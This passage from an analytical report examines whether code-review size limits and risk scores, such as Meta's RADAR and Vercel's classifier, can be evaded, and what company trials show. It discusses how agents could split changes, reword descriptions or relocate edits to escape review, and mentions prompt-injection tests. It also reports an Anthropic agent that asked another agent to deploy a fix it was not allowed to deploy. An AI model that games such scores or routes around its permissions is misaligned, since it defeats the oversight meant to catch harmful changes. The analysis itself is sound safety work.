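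Splitting deposits, known as structuring, is an offence only if it is done to avoid a report. A shopkeeper who banks $9,000 every evening because that is what the till holds commits no offence, although the bank's records might look the same as a money launderer's. The defendant in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) was a gambler who owed a casino $160,000. He had learned that a large cash payment would trigger a report, and went from bank to bank buying cheques for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was a crime. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, but prosecutors must still show that the customer knew about the reports and meant to avoid them. Such cases prove that some people split deposits to avoid reports, but they can't show what share of deposits below the limit are split for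 that reason.

### How far the comparison with software agents goes

The studies show that people and firms exploit a known threshold when the gain outweighs the drawbacks, but they don't show that any given AI agent does the same. An agent that can read a repository's rules is in a similar situation, since it can see the limit and any change above it is delayed. But a merging firm wants profit and an official may want a particular supplier, whereas an agent might have no tendency to avoid review unless its training or instructions produced one.

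If an agent did respond to a size limit, it would probably split its work, since making extra pieces may take it so little effort. Elections may have restrained Italian mayors, and the threat of prison presumably deters some depositors, but voters and courts cannot punish an agent in any comparable way. The company that runs the agent can retrain or replace it, which might change later behaviour without deterring the agent beforehand.

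Code leaves better evidence than procurement records, which hold little more than values, dates and categories. A repository keeps every line, so a researcher could check whether four 90-line changes add up to one 360-line feature. It would still be hard to estimate how many small changes to expect without a limit, because good programmers make small changes anyway. A company could compare the sizes of its changes before and after it introduced a limit, as in the Czech study, but the result would be misleading if the company had switched to a new model in the meantime. Giving similar repositories different limits over the same period, as Colombia does with its public bodies, would avoid that problem.

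## How well size and history predict harmful changes

A size limit is worth evading or defending only if size helps predict harm. If large changes were no more dangerous than small ones, the limit would pick changes for review almost at random, whether or not anyone split their work. Software engineers have studied this for over 25 years under the name just-in-time defect prediction, which estimates, when an author submits a change, how likely it is to cause a fault.

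### The features

Audris Mockus and David Weiss published an early model in 2000 for the software of a large telephone switch. It used the number of subsystems and files touched, the lines added and the number of separate modification requests. Most later models score each change alone, but this one scored whole projects, each of which could contain many changes, so dividing the same work into more pieces would not have made it look smaller.

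The best-known of these comes from Kamei, Shihab and colleagues (2013), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*. They used 14 features in five groups:

| Group | What the features measure |
|---|---|
| Spread | Subsystems, directories and files touched, and how evenly the edits fall across the files |
| Size | Lines added, lines deleted, and the length of the files beforehand |
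| Purpose | Whether the change repairs a fault |
| History | How many people have changed these files, how often and how recently |
| Experience | How many changes the author has made before, overall, recently and in this part of the code |

The evenness feature uses entropy to measure how evenly a change's edited lines are spread across files. If a change touches n files and file k receives a share pₖ of the edited lines, the score is −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, divided by log₂ n so that it runs from 0 to 1. Edits of 30, 20 and 10 lines to three files score 0.92, while edits of 58, 1 and 1 lines score about 0.15. The idea is that an author who works in many places at once has more to keep track of.

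On more than 250,000 changes from eleven projects, the model caught 64% of the changes that caused faults. Reviewers who followed its ranking and read only a fifth of the modified code would have seen 35% of the faulty changes.

Small changes are not reliably safe. Zeller's lecture slides, *Learning from Mistakes*, cite a finding that 4% of one-line changes introduce new errors, and another that repairs are two to three times smaller than other changes. Yet in the open-source projects that Kamei and colleagues studied, a change was more likely to cause a fault if it was a repair. They also cite a study of four operating systems in which 15% to 24% of repairs were wrong and affected users. Exempting small changes therefore lets through many repairs, which are riskier than their size suggests.

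From 2019, researchers tried deep learning models that read the changed code instead of counting its lines. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) retested two of them, DeepJIT and CC2Vec, on almost ten years of changes. According to *Bridging Expert Knowledge with Deep Learning Techniques for Just-In-Time Defect Prediction* (2024), neither beat LApredict, a simple model whose only input is the number of lines added. CC2Vec's original results were also inflated because the model had seen the test changes, without their labels, during training. Pornprasit and Tantithamthavorn (*JITLine*, 2021) excluded those changes from training, and CC2Vec's combined score for catching faults and avoiding false alarms fell by 38.5% on one project and 45.7% on another.

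*Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2022) found that DeepJIT did worse than feature-based models on six projects by every measure except the share of faults found when reviewers read only 20% of the lines. In *Bridging Expert Knowledge*, combining the two approaches worked better than either alone, which suggests that the code contains information the counts leave out. Size therefore helps somewhat in predicting defects, but a line count that ties with a weak neural network may still be a poor basis for skipping review.

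### Tracing a fault to its cause

All these models need examples of past changes that caused faults, but few projects record which change caused each fault. The usual method, called SZZ after its inventors' initials, infers this from repairs. It searches the project's log for words such as "bug" or "fix", finds the lines that each repair altered, and treats whichever earlier change last modified those lines as the cause.

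Suppose a programmer writes a line in March that divides a restaurant bill by the number of guests, and a colleague renames a variable on that line in May. In June the program crashes on a booking with no guests, and someone repairs the line. SZZ traces the repaired line to its most recent edit, so it identifies the harmless renaming in May as the source of the bug. If the repair only adds a new check above the line, basic SZZ has no altered line to trace and identifies no source.

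A different mistake occurs when a change breaks code elsewhere. If the division was safe until somebody changed a booking helper to allow parties of zero, SZZ still identifies the billing code as the source of the bug, because the fix was made there. A model trained on such labels could learn to rate billing changes as dangerous and changes to the shared helper as safe, which would give it the same blind spot as a path rule.

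*Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) warns that this kind of tracing can be extremely inaccurate, and that the errors badly affect the predictions. Meta has better labels because its engineers must investigate every severe outage and record what triggered it, which is often a particular diff. These records omit faults that never caused an outage, and they depend on the checks already in place. At Meta, diffs with more reviewers and better-tested files caused more outages, presumably because engineers take extra care over code they already distrust.

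### Meta's path list and its replacements

Meta restricts code changes at sensitive times, such as the holiday shopping season. It once used a path rule to do this. An expert in each area listed the folders where a change seemed most likely to cause an outage, and Meta's tools held any diff that touched those folders. Mockus and colleagues replayed past diffs to see what the rule would have caught, then compared it with two statistical models set to hold the same share of diffs, 27.3%.

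| How Meta chose the diffs to hold | Outage-causing diffs caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| At random (expected) | 27% | 73% |
| Experts' list of paths | 38% | 62% |
| Model of file risk | 56% | 44% |
| Model of the whole diff | 61% | 39% |

This is unusually direct evidence that path rules can work poorly. The experts knew the code, but their list missed more than 60% of the diffs that caused outages.

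Most of the improvement came from picking better locations. The file model scores each file mainly on whether it was involved in an earlier outage, whether it belongs to the core services, and how long it is. A diff takes the score of its riskiest file. Although this is still a location rule, it did at least as well as the model of the whole diff when Meta held fewer than 20% of diffs. A company that wants to keep a path rule could therefore improve it considerably by basing its list of paths on its outage records.

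Meta used the whole-diff model in its winter 2023 freeze and held 16% of diffs. About a third of those went ahead after the author gave a reason. Compared with the previous winter, 42% more diffs landed and outages fell by 52%. Other things may have changed between the two winters, so the improvement may not all be due to the model.

### The 2024 outage study

In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could improve on the regression Meta was using. They split diffs from one organisation within the company by date, so that the models trained only on diffs from before the test period. The training set had 855,282 diffs from January 2022 to early May 2023, with 1,981 outages. The test set had 181,052 diffs from July to early October 2023, with 305 outages.

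The regression added up weighted features, including the lines changed relative to the size of the file, the number of files, earlier outages in the same file or folder, the importance of the service and the author's record. The language models read the diff's title, test plan and code. StarBERT was an older, general-purpose model. iCodeLlama-34B was trained on Meta's code, and iDiffLlama-13B, which was less than half its size, was also trained on past diffs.

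The researchers first left the two Llama models unchanged and trained a small separate classifier on each model's internal representation of each diff. They then tried what they call risk alignment, training the language model itself to output 1 for a diff that caused an outage and 0 for any other. They used the probability the model gave to 1 as the risk score.

When the regression held back the riskiest 5%, 10% and 50% of diffs, it caught 18.7%, 27.9% and 84.6% of the outages, respectively. The table gives every model's results as outages missed.

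| Share of outages missed | Holding 5% | Holding 10% | Holding 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice (expected) | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| Regression | 81.3% | 72.1% | 15.4% |
| StarBERT | 88.5% | 76.4% | 31.1% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, separate classifier | 89.2% | 82.0% | 30.8% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, separate classifier | 87.9% | 77.4% | 24.3% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, risk-aligned | 76.4% | 64.3% | 17.0% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, risk-aligned | 73.8% | 57.7% | 11.5% |

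Reading the code helped only after the models had trained on outages, and the smaller model's experience with diffs helped more than the larger one's size. The best model still missed about 225 of the 305 outages when it held 5% of diffs, and about 35 when it held half. It did nearly as well in a second organisation whose diffs it had never trained on, where it missed 78.1%, 60.6% and 11.2% of 160 outages as it held more diffs.

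Meta has kept developing the score. Adams and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that it might catch 60% of outage-causing diffs while flagging 10%, compared with 42.3% for the best model in the 2024 study. The 60% figure is an example of how Meta tunes the score and isn't backed by a test set, so the true improvement is uncertain. On its engineering blog, Meta describes the score as a fine-tuned Llama model that uses both code and metadata. It lists 19 uses, and a later one is automatic approval. The company is also building models for configuration changes, which cause another large group of outages that a code-only score cannot catch.

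### Prime Video's features

File histories and author records don't help with a new project, and programmers may object to a system that scores them. Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, has tried to predict risky changes without either kind of record. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Suh and colleagues (2026) started with 377 incident reports that blamed a change. They kept the cases they could link to a change with high confidence, in the 40 software packages with the most such cases. This left 149 risky changes, and they added 2,831 safe ones to match the rate at Prime Video, where about 5% of production changes lead to a reported incident.

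The study described each change with 28 features. Some measured size, such as lines added and files changed. Others measured the structure of the code, such as branching and nesting depth, and the rest covered style violations and the type of change. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model, extracted most of the numbers, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, made the predictions.

| Method | Risky changes caught | Missed | Flagged changes that were risky |
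|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, all features | 78.8% | 21.2% | 92.6% |
| XGBoost, code structure only | 77.8% | 22.2% | 85.3% |
| XGBoost, size only | 60.8% | 39.2% | 54.1% |
| Regression, all features | 19.9% | 80.1% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown six examples | 77.9% | 22.1% | 15.7% |

Size alone missed almost twice as many risky changes as structure alone and raised more false alarms. Dropping the size features from the full model increased the share of risky changes it caught to 82.2%, but also increased false alarms. Similarly, Graves, Karr and colleagues found in *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History* (2000) that a module's length did not help predict its future faults once they accounted for how often it had changed. Length seems to be useful mostly because it correlates with other predictors.

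The high scores should be treated with some caution. Kurup and colleagues divided the data into ten parts at random, not by date, so the model could learn from changes made after the ones it was tested on. The 149 risky changes came from only 100 code reviews, so closely related changes may have been in both the training and test data. The structural features also partly describe the file being edited, so the decision-tree method might have learned to recognise trouble-prone packages, which would help explain why it did so much better than the regression. Prime Video had not yet tried the system on live releases. On *ApacheJIT* (2022), a public dataset of open-source changes labelled by fault tracing, XGBoost caught more of the faulty changes (87.5%), but only 68.9% of the changes it flagged were faulty.

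Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught nearly as many risky changes as XGBoost, but also flagged about 620 safe ones. The Claude model is over a year old, and newer models may do better.

### Why rare harm makes a score look better or worse

The base rate is the share of all changes that are harmful. It was 5% in the Prime Video data and 0.17% in Meta's test set. If the base rate is p, a score catches a share r of harmful changes, and it wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, then the share of its flags that are correct is

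pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

For Prime Video's best model, r was 0.788 and f was about 0.0033, or nine false alarms among 2,831 safe changes. By the formula, 93% of the changes it flags would be harmful when p is 0.05, but only 29% would be at Meta's p of 0.0017, with r and f unchanged. Meta's regression worked at that lower p. Holding the 5% of diffs it rated riskiest meant holding about 9,050 diffs to catch 57 outages, or one outage for every 159 diffs held.

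Researchers sometimes test on balanced data, which hides this problem. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (2025) tested models that predict security flaws in the Linux kernel and the video software FFmpeg. The usual test sets had slightly more dangerous changes than safe ones. With a realistic mix, a standard summary score for the models' precision fell by 89% to 98%. Even with training on realistic data, the best model scored only 0.134 on FFmpeg and 0.031 on Linux, out of a possible 1.

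Harmful changes are rare, which makes a low-risk tier look good, as in the earlier example of 1,000 invented changes. The half of Meta's diffs that the regression rated safest caused about 47 outages, or one per 1,900 diffs, but a half chosen at random would have caused only about one per 590 diffs.

### Agents and refactoring

Many rules treat some types of change, such as refactoring, as safe. In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this for agents. They looked for breaking changes, which alter a function or class in a way that can stop other code from using it, for instance by renaming it or removing a parameter. Their tool compared the code before and after 23,333 Python file edits by agents and 36,991 by people, all from pull requests in public GitHub projects.

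| Stated type of change | Agents' edits with a potential break | People's edits with a potential break |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fix | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All | 3.45% | 7.40% |

A rule that checks new features closely and lets refactoring through with little review makes sense for changes written by people, at least when the harm is a broken interface. Agents' refactoring broke interfaces more than twice as often as their new features did, so applying the same rule to agents would relax checks where their breakage was most common. The refactoring label also misses a lot of refactoring. Ferdous and colleagues cite a finding that over 53% of agents' refactoring happens inside changes made mainly for another purpose.

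These breaks are only potential. Renaming a function is often the purpose of a refactoring, and it does no harm if the author updates every call to it. The tool doesn't check whether any code calls the function. The comparison between agents and people is also less reliable than the number of edits suggests, because the human pull requests averaged 36 relevant file edits each and the agents' about 5. A few very large human projects could have changed the human figures substantially. The differences among the agents' own types of work don't depend on that comparison, so they are more reliable.

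Agents' confidence scores barely predicted which edits might break something. Almost every agent pull request scored 8, 9 or 10 out of 10, and the share of edits with a potential break at those scores was 3.94%, 3.96% and 3.16% respectively. A rule that skipped review at 10 would have exempted about 63% of the edits and missed 57% of the potential breaks, only slightly better than skipping the same share of edits at random. Ferdous and colleagues treat the scores as the agents' own but do not explain how they were produced, so the scores may not reflect the agents' judgement of whether the code was safe.

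### When a low score earns a reward

Goodhart's law applies to a trained score as much as to a line limit. Kamei and colleagues cite a study of Linux and the database PostgreSQL in which changes submitted between midnight and 4 a.m. had more faults than those submitted in the morning, plausibly because the programmers were tired. A model could use the hour to predict faults if programmers didn't consider it when submitting changes. But if the company began holding night-time changes, a tired programmer could wait until 9 a.m. and submit the same code. Even without such a rule, the hour wouldn't help predict an agent's faults, because agents don't get tired.

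Developers in Meta's data mostly had little reason to care about their risk scores, except during freezes. When Meta held a diff, it showed the developer why the score was high and what might lower it, according to Abreu and colleagues. That is good practice if the advice makes the code safer. But in the data, fewer reviewers and less testing went with lower risk, so Mockus and colleagues had to avoid models that seemed to recommend both. A person would see that cutting review and testing to reduce risk is absurd, but training that rewarded low scores could push an agent to do it.

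Splitting a change can let it avoid review even when the risk score is accurate. If a company reviews any change with more than a 1% chance of causing an outage, an agent could submit a change with a 2% chance as four pieces with a 0.5% chance each. The score is correct for every piece and all four skip review, yet together they still have almost a 2% chance of causing an outage (1 − 0.995⁴).

Models that read the code are harder to evade by changing a count, but Meta's risk-aligned models also read the title and test plan. The author writes both, so training could lead an agent to describe the same code more reassuringly. A file's outage history is harder for an author to alter, but the author can avoid the file by moving the change elsewhere or making it indirectly.

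None of these studies trained an agent to get a low score and then measured how many harmful changes the score still caught. The Kenyan phone experiment measured the effect of disclosing a rule, but its figures may not apply to agents and code. A company also wouldn't quickly notice the loss of accuracy in its own records. If the half of its changes rated low-risk normally caused one outage per 1,900 changes and an agent's habits doubled that rate, the next 2,000 low-risk changes would cause roughly two outages instead of one, and the company couldn't distinguish that increase from chance.

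## Results from companies that let low-risk changes skip human review

Some companies already use a rule or a risk score to decide whether a person reads a change, and several published results in 2026. Meta has the largest record. Its RADAR system had reviewed more than half a million diffs when Adams and colleagues described it in May.

### How RADAR decides

RADAR's entry conditions depend on who or what wrote the diff.

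| Source of the diff | Entry conditions | Risk-score limit | AI review of each diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codemod with a fixed recipe | Engineers have vetted the recipe | None | No |
| Codemod that uses a language model | Engineers have vetted its set-up | Usually the safest 20% | Yes |
| Runbook (a stored prompt for an agent) | Clean 60-day record, daily cap | Safest 20%, or 50% for runbooks on an approved list | Yes |
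| Person | Suitable job and experience, place on an on-call rota | Safest 5% by default | Yes |

Diffs from codemods with a fixed recipe face the fewest restrictions, since they skip both the risk score and the AI reviewer and have no daily cap. This is reasonable if the recipe is right, but a mistake in it would recur in every diff the codemod produces.

Runbooks face more conditions. Over the previous 60 days, a runbook must have caused no production incidents, had few diffs reverted or rejected by human reviewers, and landed enough diffs to judge its record. Its daily cap is between 10 and 2,000 diffs. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. It also blocks any runbook whose name contains certain words, such as "test", to stop agents from altering tests unsupervised. That rule checks only the name, so it would miss a runbook that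 edits tests but doesn't have a blocked word in its name.

RADAR next applies fixed exclusions. It will not approve changes to open-source code, to code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting), or to anything that needs an additional review. For diffs written by people, it also checks for forbidden phrases in the code and for file names with certain prefixes or suffixes.

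The risk score is the one Meta trained on its outage records. Each organisation within Meta can set its own limits as percentiles of the score. A limit at the 20th percentile, for example, admits the 20% of diffs with the lowest scores. One organisation has set its limit for bots so loosely that the AI reviewer effectively makes the decision alone.

That reviewer looks for signs of safety, such as formatting, new tests, extra logging and the removal of unused code, and for signs of risk, such as bugs, security flaws and large structural changes. A single sign of risk sends the diff to a person, and approval requires a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. The confidence requirement may exclude few diffs by itself if the scores cluster near the top of the scale, as they did in the study by Ferdous and colleagues, which used a different scoring system.

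An approved diff from a bot goes through some final fixed checks, then lands after a set waiting period unless a person rejects it first. Diffs from people go through two stages. If a diff passes the first, its author can land it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. In the second, RADAR applies stricter criteria to decide whether to waive that later review.

### Meta's incident and revert rates

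Meta's RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%. RADAR-reviewed diffs were reverted at one third the rate of other diffs and caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate. Meta has not published the underlying rates.

Both ratios cover all the diffs that RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it didn't land. Some of those may have landed later with human approval, while others may never have landed and so couldn't have caused harm. If none of them landed, and the comparison group contains only landed diffs, the ratios per landed diff would be about 1/2 for reverts and 1/31 for incidents.

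The bigger problem is selection. RADAR approves diffs because they look safe, while the comparison group includes the hard and dangerous work it would never accept. In the 2024 outage study, the half of diffs that the best model rated safer had about one eighth the outage rate of the other half, though Meta had reviewed both halves the same way. RADAR can use a stricter cutoff than the safer half, and it also uses exclusions, track records and an AI reviewer, so selection might explain all of the one-fiftieth ratio.

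Selection could even hide harm from skipping review. If human review would have halved the number of incidents among these diffs, then skipping it doubled their incident rate and raised the ratio from one hundredth to one fiftieth, which would still look excellent.

The total also mixes very different kinds of work. Meta's runbooks landed about 3,000 diffs a week, while RADAR reviewed up to 25,000 a day, so most diffs on the busiest days must have come from codemods, other bots and people. Results from a codemod that reorders import statements are weak evidence of how safely an agent can write new features without review.

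Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't causal. They also report that experts examined every incident and, apparently, judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This judgment addresses the right question, but it relies on imagining a review that never took place. A better test would send a random share of the diffs that RADAR approves to human reviewers anyway. This would be slow even at Meta. If other diffs caused incidents at 0.17%, the rate in the 2024 test set, RADAR's incident rate would be about one in 30,000 diffs. A trial would need roughly 700,000 diffs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the incident rate.

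Meta has also relaxed the risk-score limit from the 25th percentile to the 50th. Adams and colleagues conclude that this increased automation without making the system less safe. They give RADAR's approval rate after the change, 60.31%, but not the rate before it. Their revert and incident ratios cover all 535,290 diffs, so we can't tell from them whether incidents rose after the change. Other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

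Meta reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", which can't be literally true because a duration can't fall by more than 100%. DX's *what are code reviews even for* takes the figure to mean 3.3 times faster, a cut of about 70%. If Meta meant that human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer, the cut would be about 77%. The median time that diffs spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%.

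### Vercel's trial

*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a trial at Vercel, a company that hosts websites. Vercel compared changes that skipped review with similar ones that didn't, in one large repository that holds its marketing site, sign-up flow and customer dashboards. Engineers there had been approving over half of all pull requests without a comment.

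Google's Gemini, a language model, reads the diff, title and description of each pull request and labels it high-risk or low-risk. Changes that affect authentication, payments, security, infrastructure or data integrity are high-risk and need human approval. Two fixed rules override the model. Any pull request that touches 100 or more files counts as high-risk, and any that touches a path protected by code owners needs human review.

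The model must quote lines from the diff as evidence before labeling a change, and it defaults to low risk if it finds no evidence of risk. Vercel says it tuned the model to prefer false alarms to misses. But the default makes misses more likely when the danger isn't visible in the diff, as with the shared date helper that changes every invoice. Refactoring also counts as low-risk, although Ferdous and colleagues found potentially breaking changes in agents' refactoring.

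The model labelled 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high-risk, so the other 7% and 8% went into the low tier. If all of these changes were risky, those would be the false negative rates. The post doesn't explain who decided which changes belonged in each category.

During the trial, engineers could ask for a review of a low-risk change but didn't need one.

| Low-risk pull requests | Number | Reverts | Revert rate |
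|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped human review | 671 | 0 | 0% (95% upper bound 0.6%) |
| Received a voluntary review | 513 | 2 | 0.39% |

Vercel's usual revert rate for all changes had been 1.7%, so the low tier contained safer work, at least by this measure. But the trial was too small to show whether skipping review made that work less safe. If review had no effect on reverts, there would be about a 19% chance of both reverts occurring in the reviewed group. The upper bound of 0.6% is also higher than the reviewed group's rate. Vercel would have needed about 6,000 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the revert rate from 0.39%.

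Vercel also did not assign reviews at random. Engineers who felt unsure about a change had more reason to ask for a review, which would put the riskier changes in the reviewed group. Some teams just liked reviewing each other's work, and 70% of the voluntary reviews had no comments. The repository gets just over 400 pull requests a week, so the 1,184 in the table probably cover only a few weeks, and faults that take longer to appear may not have surfaced.

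Only one rollback (a return to an earlier release) during the trial involved an incident. It followed a change to the code that redirects visitors between pages. The model had labelled the change high-risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it. One case can't show whether human review is safer than skipping it, but it does show that a correct label helps only if the reviewer finds the fault.

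Skipping easy reviews may have helped with the difficult ones. Reviewers' weekly load fell from 13 pull requests to about 5, and the wait for a first review of large high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9.0. The share of reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes could have contributed. Still, a classifier that lets a few risky changes through could reduce harm overall if it leaves reviewers enough time to catch more of the rest.

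### Zero incidents in small samples

Other companies report similarly clean results from even less data. Customer.io's AI reviewer approved more than 500 pull requests over three months without a production incident, according to Bates. This is weak evidence of safety, because if 500 average diffs from Meta's 2024 test set had landed, there would have been a 43% chance that none caused an incident.

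Intercom's pilot of just over 100 AI-approved pull requests had no reverts, which is consistent with a true revert rate of up to 3.7%. AI now approves over 19% of the company's pull requests without a human reviewer. Intercom also reports that downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while the number of deployments doubled. Downtime affects customers more directly than reverts do, but the company changed much else about how it builds software over the same period, so the drop may have other causes.

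At Rewind, North reports no reverts or incidents from AI-approved changes, which make up about 40% of all changes. The figures cover two weeks, and the AI's verdicts did not affect what merged in the first week. Many of the approved changes were one-line updates to a new version of an internal library that Rewind had already tested. North expects the approval rate to fall as more original code enters the system and asks readers to treat the early numbers as directional. When people also reviewed a change the AI had approved, they agreed with the approval about 99% of the time. Human reviewers cannot be relied on to notice faults, which weakens this evidence.

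### Reverts as a measure of safety

A fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change rather than repair it. Many faults are repaired instead. The difference between reverts and repairs matters for agents, because two studies of overlapping sets of public GitHub projects from 2025 rank agents very differently.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) looked for reverts within 90 days of a merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later pull requests that fixed a fault in the original change within 30 days. The researchers first found fixes that touched the same files, then used human annotators and a language model to check whether each fix repaired the original change. In a sample of the model's positive verdicts, 90% were correct.

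| Author | Reverts within 90 days | Confirmed fixes within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| People | 11.5% | 2.3% |

Codex's changes were reverted least often but most often needed confirmed fixes. Devin's were reverted most often but needed fixes less often than Codex's. A company that chose its agent by revert rate alone could therefore pick the one whose work most often needed repair. The fix rates for Cursor and Claude Code come from only 153 and 63 changes, respectively.

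The human fix rate covers a slightly shorter period, in which the agents' combined rate was 3.7%. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents and people within the same projects and found that the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people, with a 95% range of 1.10 to 2.39. About 70% of the pull requests that repaired an agent's work came from that same agent. An agent that repairs its own faults can cause many of them and still have almost none of its changes reverted.

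Neither measure is exact. Kraishan identified reverts by their commit messages, which misses faulty code that people rewrote instead of reverting. The search covered commits to the most changed file in each pull request, so it may also have counted reverts of other changes to that file. That could explain why the human revert rate was 11.5%, much higher than Vercel's 1.7%. People also choose which tasks to give each agent, so some of the differences may come from the tasks rather than the author.

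In Intercom's server code, the revert rate was 0.53% for AI-written changes and 5.39% for human-written ones. These figures compare changes by who wrote them, not by whether they skipped human review. Since agents drive nearly all pull requests in Intercom's main codebases, the few that people still write may be unusually difficult or urgent.

A revert rate can also fall while the number of faults rises. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at an unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the company began approving some automatically near the end of that period. Reverts as a share of all pull requests declined slightly, but the estimated number of reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold as the number of pull requests per developer rose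 1.8-fold. Users are affected by the number of faults, so a lower rate doesn't help them if volume grows faster than the rate falls. The study rules out only a sudden drop in quality, because its measures miss incidents and faults that nobody has fixed.

Checking the approvals themselves would avoid some of these problems. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* reports that people at Anthropic re-examine a sample of automated approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones. The article gives no error rate from that sample. It does estimate that the company's automated reviewers would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which is a useful gain but would still have let about two thirds through.

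### Authors who want a low tier

None of these companies reports a test in which authors tried to get risky work into the low-risk tier by splitting, relocating or disguising it. The closest evidence is incidental and comes from cases where authors had a reason to prefer one tier.

*How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) describes how Ona uses the AI code reviewer it sells on its own code. The AI can approve a pull request of fewer than 1,000 lines if the changes don't touch any of five sensitive areas, such as authentication and database migrations. A person still merges it. Engineers cannot label their own changes low-risk, which Stark says removes the temptation to game the system, but they can still get a low-risk rating by splitting their work into smaller pull requests.

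Ona's engineers moved towards smaller pull requests, which Ona describes as a benefit. The number they merged in four weeks rose from 1,316 to 4,149, with nearly the same number of people. Some of that increase could be the same work split into more pull requests, and Ona gives no line counts to check this. The reported tripling of deployments adds no information, because the weekly figures are just the merged pull requests divided by four. Ona's account is evidence that approval got faster, but without revert or incident figures it doesn't show whether approval stayed safe.

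At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew larger as their number increased. The median size rose from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. The company had a target for merged pull requests, which gave developers a reason to split their work even without a size limit, but they apparently didn't do so on a large scale. Automatic approval began too late in the study to show whether it changed their habits.

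Meta tested how authors respond to a high risk score in a five-week randomised trial on 15,794 diffs with scores in the riskiest 5%, which Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues describe in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. For half of the diffs, Meta assigned an extra reviewer and warned the author before landing if neither that reviewer nor another recommended expert had approved the diff. Authors could dismiss the warning by giving a reason. The share of diffs that ended below the high-risk threshold was 9.56% higher, in relative terms, in this group than in the other half. Paraspatki and colleagues note that getting below the threshold spared authors the extra review.

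The researchers treat the lower scores as a sign of safer code, and reviewers did leave more comments. But the trial didn't measure incidents, so its results can't show whether the diffs were safer or only scored better. Diff authors in the same group also abandoned 13% more diffs. Some may have dropped a bad idea, while others may have resubmitted the work in smaller pieces. The trial would have missed those resubmissions, because it assigned each diff separately and excluded any outside the riskiest 5%.

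Vercel prepared for a different kind of deliberate attack. It tests its model against three ways of hiding instructions in a pull request, and does not automatically approve changes from first-time contributors. According to the post, a successful attack would at worst get one low-risk pull request approved. That seems too optimistic, since an attacker would want the model to label a high-risk change as low-risk. The protected paths would limit the damage only where the code owners' list is complete.

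An episode at Anthropic shows that an agent can, without being told to, look for another way to make a change it isn't allowed to make. An agent there could diagnose incidents but was not allowed to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it asked a second agent, which could write code, to push a fix. A human review stopped this. Clinton says the agent acted on its own initiative, but gives no evidence that it was trying to evade the restriction rather than just get the bug fixed. Anthropic concluded that an agent's access to other agents should count as part of its own access.

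### Harm that builds up over many changes

All these records track harm one change at a time. Suppose three services call each other in a chain that ends at a database, and each service makes up to two attempts at each call. One request to the first service can then cause up to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 requests to the database. Now suppose three separate diffs each raise the limit in one service from two attempts to three. Each diff could pass as better error handling, which RADAR's AI reviewer counts as a sign of safety, and each raises the maximum load by only half. Together they raise it from 8 requests to 27.

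The extra load does no harm until the database slows and calls start to fail. The repeated requests might then turn a brief fault into an outage, perhaps months after the diffs landed. Investigators would probably record whatever slowed the database as the trigger. Even if they found the repeated requests, they might struggle to trace the outage to any single diff, and engineers could fix the problem by adding a limit elsewhere without reverting anything. All three diffs would remain in the company's records as safe automatic approvals. Meta's daily caps might slow such a build-up if the diffs came from one runbook, but they would not detect it.

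## Incidents in which a change judged routine caused serious harm

After a large outage, the company responsible often publishes a report on what changed, which checks the change passed and how it did harm. These reports can show step by step how a risky change got through, which is hard to learn from revert rates. Since 2024, three major accidents and one deliberate attack have involved files or data that the people responsible treated as routine.

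### CrowdStrike's content update, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors customers' computers for attacks. The program on each computer, called the sensor, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a crash there can bring down the whole machine.

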